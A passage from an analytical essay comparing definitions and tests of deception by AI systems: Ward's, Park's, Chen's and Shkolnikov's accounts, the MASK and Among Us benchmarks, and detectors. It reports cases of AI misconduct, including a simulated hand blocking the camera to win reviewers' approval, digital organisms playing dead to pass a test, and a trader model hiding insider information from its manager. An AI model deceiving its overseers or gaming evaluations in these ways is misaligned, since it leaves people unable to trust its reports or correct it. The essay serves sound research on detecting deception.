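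Something similar could happen with robots. Suppose a faulty software update makes a thousand warehouse robots light their warning lamps in safe aisles. Workers keep out of the way, and the robots deliver parcels faster. At first this is just a fault. If the company notices the improvement, finds out why it happened and decides not to fix the fault, the false warnings continue because they mislead people. They have then acquired a deceptive function, although the lamps work exactly as before. This distinction seems right for judging the company's conduct, but a worker who retreats from an empty aisle on the first day may not see why it matters, since he has the same false belief before and after the company's decision.

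A first deception can also be deliberate. Someone telling her first lie has no history of successful lies. Artiga and Paternotte reply that an intention can provide a function without any history. A screwdriver is for turning screws even if nobody has ever used it, because somebody made it for that purpose. Smith, who has a functional theory of self-deception, holds instead that something has a function only if it reproduces something earlier, so an intention that occurs just once cannot provide a function.

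This disagreement matters for robots that plan. The robot arm in the bottle game chose its misleading movement by predicting what an observer would infer, so the choice didn't depend on past success. One could extend Artiga and Paternotte's view by saying that the movement had a deceptive function the first time the robot made it, because the planner selected it for its predicted effect. The sceptic may reply that this is just an intention. Perhaps it is, but an engineer can find the selection in the program, whatever we call it. If a robot made the same movement while trying out random ones, the movement would not have a deceptive function, at least until the robot repeated it because of its effect.

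Deceptive traits might also seem too short-lived to have functions, since targets learn or evolve to resist them. Artiga and Paternotte answer that a function can depend on recent history, and that a trait doesn't have to spread to a whole population to have one. If a robot's trick worked last month, it can have the function of misleading people even if it stops working next month. But if the robot kept using the trick for years after everyone had stopped falling for it, only because nobody had updated its software, past deception would no longer explain why the trick persisted. It is unclear when the trick would change from a failed attempt to a leftover habit, and Artiga and Paternotte accept that there may be no principled way to decide how recent the relevant history must be.

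It can also be hard to tell whether a behaviour works by misleading people. Suppose the shop robot that lingers in the storeroom before bringing out a kettle learned to do so because customers who waited spent more. They may have thought the kettle was one of the last and bought it quickly, or they may have looked at the toasters while they waited and bought one of those as well. The lingering has a deceptive function only in the first case. The robot's training data would show a rise in sales either way, so someone would have to find out what the customers had been thinking.

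## What definitions and tests of AI deception count

The robot with the kettles shows how hard it can be to tell whether a behaviour works by misleading people. AI researchers also have to decide what counts as deception, and many don't define it. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) describes a review of 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games, 39% of which gave no formal definition of deception. The papers came from work on social games, cybersecurity and AI-driven game worlds, which have no common vocabulary or measure.

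Four definitions from AI research all allow deception without speech, but they differ on whether anyone has to be fooled. Three cases without words help compare them.

### A feint, a hand and a test

DeepMind built AlphaStar to play StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players command armies and can see only part of the map. According to *AI Deception* (2023), a survey by Park, Goldstein and colleagues, AlphaStar learned to feint, sending forces to an area as a distraction without going on to attack there. The survey says such feints helped AlphaStar outperform 99.8% of active human players, but that figure doesn't measure how often a feint misled anyone.

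The same survey describes how researchers at OpenAI trained a simulated robot to grasp a ball. Human reviewers watched it from a particular camera angle, and their approval was its reward. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the ball, so that it seemed to be holding the ball. The reviewers approved, which reinforced the behaviour, although the hand never touched the ball.

The digital organisms come from an experiment described in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes. They were programs that copied themselves, with occasional mutations. To study how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations, a researcher named Ofria tried to stop them from evolving to replicate faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant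 if it was faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed constant at first, as he expected, but then rose. He discovered he had been giving the organisms the same inputs in every test. They had evolved to recognise those inputs, so they "played dead" in the test by not replicating and copied themselves quickly everywhere else.

Ofria used the test as a control in an experiment on evolution. He was not checking whether anything was safe, although Park and colleagues describe the behavior as cheating a safety test.

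### Ward: the target acts on a falsehood

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues developed a mathematical definition of deception in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, and Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it. Let $S$ be an agent, $T$ its target and $\phi$ a proposition. Three things must all be true for $S$ to have deceived $T$ about $\phi$:

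1. $T$ makes a decision, $D^T$, that $S$ brought about on purpose;
2. $\phi$ is false, but $T$ believes it;
3. $S$ itself doesn't believe $\phi$.

The definition explains belief and intention entirely in terms of behaviour. An agent believes $\phi$ if it acts as though it had observed that $\phi$ is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that $\phi$ is false. It intentionally causes an outcome if that outcome gives it sufficient reason to choose its policy over some alternative. Roughly, the agent would be willing to switch to the alternative if the outcome would happen anyway.

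Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a war game. $S$ is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1, and only $S$ knows which. $S$ either defends or retreats, and $T$ sees this and decides whether to attack. $T$ wants to attack only if $S$ is weak. $S$ scores 2 points if $T$ doesn't attack, and 1 point for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak.

Suppose $T$ attacks whenever $S$ retreats, and never otherwise. $S$ then scores as follows.

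| | $S$ defends, so $T$ holds back | $S$ retreats, so $T$ attacks |
|---|---|---|
| $S$ is strong | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0 |
| $S$ is weak | 2 | 1 |

$S$ does best to defend every time. $T$ does best to leave a defender alone, since nine out of ten are strong.

When $S$ is weak, all three conditions hold. $T$ does not attack, just as it would not if it had seen that $S$ was strong, but it would have attacked if it had seen that $S$ was weak. So $T$ falsely believes that $S$ is strong. $S$ doesn't believe this, because it would defend whether it was strong or weak. $S$ defends in order to prevent the attack, since a weak $S$ would retreat and score 3 if $T$ were never going to attack.

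$S$ makes no statement in this game. It could send $T$ a sentence instead, but mathematically that would be just another choice that $T$ observes. But deception here requires success. If $T$ sees that $S$ is weak and attacks, $T$ has no false belief, and $S$ has only tried to deceive it.

The war game also differs from an ordinary trick because the deception is closer to preserving a false belief than to creating one. $S$ always defends, so $T$ learns nothing from seeing it defend. $T$ thought $S$ was 90% likely to be strong beforehand, and still thinks so. By Skyrms's measure, the signal carries no information and therefore no misinformation. The weak $S$ deceives $T$ by not retreating, since a retreat would have revealed its weakness.

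Defining belief by decisions also has a drawback. Suppose the visitor thinks the parcel is in the south room but goes home without looking. If he would have gone home whatever he learned, and the model includes no other decision of his, then he has no belief about the parcel under this definition. The robot would therefore not have deceived him in Ward's sense, even though it would have in the ordinary sense.

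Sahbane and colleagues turned the definition into a program that checks every possible situation in a game and rejects any policy that deceives the target in at least one of them. An agent trained without this check learned to bluff in the war game, while an agent trained with it learned the best honest policy. An alternative method, which removes the agent's incentive to influence the target at all, also prevented deception. But with that method the agent learned nothing in another game, where it could gain only by guiding the target's bet, honestly or otherwise. A definition that separates misleading influence from other influence is therefore useful in practice, at least in games small enough for a program to work out what everyone believes.

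### Park: a pattern that tends to mislead

Park and colleagues define deception as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" in others to achieve some outcome other than the truth. Such deception may or may not involve statements. Their examples include promises that CICERO, an AI system built by Meta, made and broke in the board game Diplomacy, and a large bet by the poker program Pluribus that made its opponents fold although Pluribus didn't have the best cards.

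Park and colleagues are less clear about whether deception requires success. Inducing a false belief means causing it, which suggests that somebody must be fooled. But they say they are looking for "regular patterns of behavior that tend towards the creation of false beliefs" in users, and a pattern can have this tendency even if it fails in a particular case. This resembles the American standard for advertising, except that Park and colleagues want the behaviour to be regular.

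They add that, for managing risk, the question is whether people would treat the behaviour as deceptive if a human did it. This test doesn't settle whether failed attempts count as deception, because people also disagree about whether a human who fools nobody has engaged in deception.

The definition is very broad because it doesn't require the system to have beliefs or goals. Language models sometimes repeat common misconceptions, such as that cracking your knuckles can give you arthritis, because they learned to imitate human writing. Park and colleagues count this as deception, since it systematically causes false beliefs and results from pursuing something other than truth. They accept that others may disagree, because such a system may not "know" that it is misleading anyone.

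### The 2025 survey: a belief that benefits the system

Another survey with nearly the same title, *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (2025), by Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, takes its definition from research on animal signals. At time $t$, a system sends a signal $Y_t$. The receiver forms a belief $X_t$ and takes an action $A_t$. The signal is deceptive if:

1. $A_t$ brings the sender an actual or potential gain;
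2. $A_t$ is a rational response to $X_t$, allowing for the receiver's limits;
3. $X_t$ conflicts with what the sender believes.

A signal can be language or an action, and the survey also allows for strategic silence. Chen and colleagues reject definitions based on false propositions partly because these definitions leave out other ways of misleading people.

The word "potential" applies only to the gain. If a visitor believes the robot at the south door but happens to find the parcel anyway, the robot may have gained nothing, but its signal could still count as deception. If he sees through the trick, he never forms the belief the definition requires.

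Chen and colleagues say that this belief may be true, as long as it conflicts with what the sender believes. Ibbieta's guards would therefore count as deceived about where Gris was, contrary to the traditional definition. But elsewhere in the survey, they say that deception induces false beliefs, so their formal conditions and their summary conflict on cases like this one, where the belief happens to be true.

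An honest misunderstanding could also meet the three conditions. Suppose a robot truthfully signals that it is about to clean a workbench, and a technician wrongly thinks that there is a gas leak and leaves. His belief conflicts with the robot's, leaving is a sensible response, and the robot gets the bench. To exclude one-off accidents like this, Chen and colleagues look for evidence of strategy. The signal should become more likely as its benefit to the sender increases, recur in similar situations, and have a measurable effect on what the receiver believes and does. They use these tests to distinguish deception from hallucination, such as when a model makes up a reference because it lacks the real one.

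These definitions require comparing the receiver's belief with the sender's, but they don't require an intention to mislead. Applying them to a simulated hand raises the question of whether its controller believes anything about the ball.

### Shkolnikov: what produced the output

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a system that tosses two coins. One determines whether it trades on insider information, and the other determines whether it admits this to the user. A quarter of the time, the system trades and doesn't admit it. Someone who saw only the output would call that deceitful, but nothing in the system selected the silence for its effect on the user.

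Shkolnikov defines deceit as producing an output that misrepresents information the system has, with the intent both to mislead the recipient and to achieve an objective, whether the system's own or somebody else's. An attempt counts even if the recipient doesn't believe the output. The output doesn't have to be a statement, although the experiments all use text.

On this account, researchers can go wrong at four points:

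- A model may report a choice that it had not made before they asked.
- It may produce a false answer although it favoured the true one, because language models usually pick their words partly at random.
- It may favour a false answer for reasons unrelated to misleading anyone.
- It may favour misleading someone because its training or instructions supplied that strategy.

To separate these possibilities, Shkolnikov ran experiments on two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, whose preferences can be measured before they pick a word. In one experiment, a model was given a log with seven warnings and asked whether there were more than five. In the situations where random selection could produce the false answer, about one answer in five was false. The models preferred the true answer in most of the situations tested, so a false answer was poor evidence that the model preferred it.

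The experiment most relevant to intent adapts an earlier test by Scheurer and colleagues. The model plays Alpha, an automated trader that has traded on a secret tip about a merger. Its manager, Amy, asks whether it had non-public information before the announcement. In some versions Amy doesn't know what prompted the trade, and in others she already knows about the tip. Gemma's preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher when Amy didn't know, and Qwen's was 13 points higher, whereas random choices would not depend on what she knew.

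The differences behind these averages depended heavily on wording, at 59 and 25 points for positively framed questions but only 8 points and 1 point for negatively framed ones. The study is a preprint by a single researcher on two models, so it is better evidence that such an effect can exist than of how large it usually is.

Shkolnikov also compared giving the model a motive for concealment with telling it outright to attribute the trade to public analysis. The explicit instruction increased the preference for concealment by a further 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. Shkolnikov concludes that none of the experiments shows that the model has a deceptive objective of its own. That matters for whether the model is an independent agent, but not for whether it committed deceit, because the definition allows someone else to supply the objective.

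### When nobody is fooled

The trick could fail in each of the wordless cases. AlphaStar's opponent might have a scout watching the main army and so leave its defenders where they are. The reviewers might see the gap between the hand and the ball through a second camera.

Playing dead in the test did eventually fail for the digital organisms, though it took Ofria more than one try. He first made the inputs in the test match those in the normal environment. The organisms then evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time, at random, so some still passed. Finally, he tracked replication rates along each line of descent and deleted any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors, so a mutant would have gained nothing by playing dead in the test.

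The next table applies the four definitions to both versions of each case. Most of its answers are inferences from the definitions, because only Park and colleagues discuss all three cases as examples of deception.

| What happens | Ward and colleagues | Park and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Shkolnikov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar feints, and the opponent moves its defenders | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if AlphaStar feinted in order to mislead |
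| The opponent sees through the feint | No | Yes, if such feints usually work | No | Yes, if AlphaStar feinted in order to mislead |
| The hand blocks the view, and the reviewers approve | Yes, if the learning system is the agent | Yes | Yes, if the controller has beliefs | No evidence of intent |
| A second camera shows the gap | No | Only if the trick usually works | No | No evidence of intent |
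| The organism plays dead and passes the test | Yes, if the evolving population is the agent | Yes | Yes, if the organism has beliefs | No evidence of intent |
| Ofria's later check catches it | No | Only if the trick usually works | No | No evidence of intent |

Ward's definition is hard to apply to the hand and the organisms because it is hard to identify the agent. Sahbane and colleagues use "agent" for a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions had different effects. A single digital organism doesn't adapt, but the population does, over many generations. The test program fits the definition more easily. It leaves the mutant alone but would have deleted it if the measured replication rate had been higher, so in Ward's thin sense the program believes that the mutant is slow.

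Under Park's definition, the answer depends on how often the trick works elsewhere. If the second camera had been there from the start, the reviewers would never have approved, and the robot would not have learned the trick. If the researchers added it later, the first failure would belong to a pattern that had misled people until then. The definition sets no number of failures that would end the pattern.

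Shkolnikov's definition is the only one that gives both rows in each pair the same answer, because it ignores the recipient's reaction. But it depends on an intention, which nobody can see. This matters for the organisms that sped up at random. Chance decided what they did in any one test, as in the system with two coins. But their odds of speeding up had evolved because those odds got some organisms past the test, which would be enough for a deceptive function but not for an intention.

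### What the tests record

Researchers often test a language model by asking it questions, which affects the kinds of deception they can find. MASK, a benchmark by Ren and colleagues (2025), scores a model's statements against beliefs the researchers elicited from it or against facts in its instructions. In an example given in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025), the instructions tell the model that it is a secret service agent guarding classified documents and that only it knows about an incident. The President then asks whether the documents are secure. A model that says they are is marked as dishonest.

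MASK is nearly the opposite of Ward's definition, because it requires a statement but doesn't require that anyone be convinced by it. The test could not include AlphaStar's feint or the simulated hand, since neither involves a statement.

Ren and colleagues present MASK as a measure of how readily a model lies. That description suits the test's design, since a lie doesn't have to be believed. But according to Smith and colleagues, at least one later study uses MASK to evaluate deception. The company xAI also uses it in its risk management framework. A good score on MASK is some evidence of what a model says under pressure, but not of whether it misleads people through silence or action.

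Games can test deception through actions as well as words. *Among Us: A Sandbox for Measuring and Detecting Agentic Deception* puts AI agents in the same game that Ahn and colleagues used, and reports that the most advanced agents are relatively better at producing deception than at detecting it. The hidden impostors' results depend largely on what the other players believe, so a rating based on those results measures success.

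An impostor's wins don't measure only deception. An impostor can win because the crewmates play badly, or lose after fooling everyone until the last round. Park and colleagues mention an earlier AI player that, according to its developer, won consistently as both an impostor and a crewmate. Crewmates don't need to deceive anyone, so some of its success probably came from being good at the game.

| Test | Does it need a statement? | Does somebody have to be fooled? |
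|---|---|---|
| MASK's honesty score | Yes | No |
| Results in *Among Us* | No | Usually, if the impostor is to win |
| Ahn and colleagues' labels for moves in *Among Us* | No | No |
| The program used by Sahbane and colleagues | No | Yes |
| Shkolnikov's measure of preference | It compares possible statements | No |

Shkolnikov's measure requires even less than an attempt, because it records how strongly the model leans towards a false answer before answering.

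According to *Contrastive representation learning for self-supervised deception detection in edge LLMs*, two other benchmarks, DarkBench and OpenDeception, label what the model outputs. DeceptionBench, which has 180 scenarios, also labels the model's written thoughts. A benchmark that labels thoughts can record a plan to mislead even if the output would fool nobody.

### Why evaluators may prefer attempts

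When a test's victims are all imaginary, as Amy and the President are, an evaluator can't ask them what they believed, and so has no successful deceptions to count. The evaluator could use real people instead, but the results would depend partly on who those people were and what they had been told to expect.

Counting only successful deceptions creates a more serious problem when the evaluator is the target, because evaluators don't notice the deceptions that fool them. If reviewers believe the hand is holding the ball, they will record a successful grasp. At the time, they can record as deception only the attempts they see through. Ofria could tell that his test had failed from the rising replication rates outside it, but many evaluators have no such independent sign.

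People who want to prevent harm also have a reason to look for attempts, since a successful deception has already caused a false belief. Smith and colleagues want a detector that recognises deceptive intent. They define strategic deception as a system "systematically attempting to cause a false belief" to accomplish some outcome. They cite Park and Ward, among others, for this definition, but Ward's definition requires the target to have a false belief, and Park's requires at least a tendency to cause one. Counting attempts is reasonable for a detector, but it changes both definitions.

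Whether a test counts attempts or successes affects what its score means. If it counts only attempts, a model that makes many clumsy ones could look worse than a model that makes a few convincing ones, although the second would mislead more people. Evaluators can avoid this problem by reporting attempts and successes separately.

### Inferring what the system was trying to do

To count attempts, an evaluator has to establish what the system believed and what it was trying to achieve. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers currently lack enough examples they can confidently label as strategic deception or as honesty. Without such examples, nobody can tell how well a deception detector works.

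They adapt a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape and can't stop doing so. An opossum plays dead by instinct when it feels threatened. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to think. They want to detect only the poker player's kind of deception. The digital organisms behaved more like the opossum, since they responded to particular inputs and didn't need to represent what Ofria or his program would conclude.

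Behaviour that looks strategic can also be a habit. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. They suggest watching what it does when its owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining, that is some evidence of a habit. Shkolnikov's experiment with Amy applies the same idea by changing what the recipient knows and checking whether the model's preference changes.

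A language model's apparently obvious lie may be part of a story. When Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the question about the classified documents, it answered in the agent's voice but also described his stiff posture and the adrenaline in his veins, so it seems to have been writing fiction. They also asked several Google models whether various instructions could plausibly come up in real use. The larger and newer models generally rated most of the MASK instructions as implausible. Smith and colleagues note that this is only suggestive, because a model may not consider whether a scenario is real until someone asks.

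If the model is writing fiction, it is unclear whom it is trying to deceive. The President is a character, and the person running the test knows that the documents don't exist. Shkolnikov's trading experiment has the same problem, because the model could be sensitive to what Amy knows only because a dishonest trader in a story would be.

The instructions may sometimes change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then struggled to get it to say otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen had a different effect. They infer that the plain instruction changed Gemini's belief about its identity. If so, a test that treats Gemini's usual answer as its belief would count its claim to be Qwen as a lie, even though Gemini believed the claim at the time.

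A wrong answer can also be a refusal. In another test, a user asks a multiple-choice question, says that the right answer will help him build a biological weapon, and demands a single letter. Picking the wrong letter seems deceptive, but the model Gemma 3 27B often did so and then added that it was deliberately trying to disrupt his plan, so the answer could hardly have been meant to fool him.

One way to avoid judging intent is to look only for statements that the model believes to be false. This test would miss some strategic deception, contrary to what Smith and colleagues suggest, because an agent can deceive with a true statement or no statement at all. They suggest it would also catch some harmless falsehoods. Starace and colleagues cite work by Dogra and colleagues in which language models used literally accurate wording to mislead readers about legislation. A detector of false statements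 could miss this, and AlphaStar's feint contains no statements to examine. Smith and colleagues also propose asking the model follow-up questions and checking whether its answers are false. This could expose a wordless trick if the system can talk and lies about what it did, but AlphaStar can't answer questions.

A model's written reasoning can also help, since a stated plan to mislead the user usually makes the label clear. But written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, so the absence of such a plan proves little. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Scientific Advisory Board Brief on AI Deception* likewise concludes that no current detection method is enough on its own.

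For a system that neither talks nor writes down its reasoning, the best available test of deception may be to change what the target can see. Researchers could have AlphaStar play some games in which its opponent sees the whole map. If AlphaStar kept sending decoys that could fool nobody, the feints would look like a habit. If it stopped, that would be evidence that the feints depended on what the opponent could see, although AlphaStar might only have learned a simple rule that decoys don't work when the whole map is visible.
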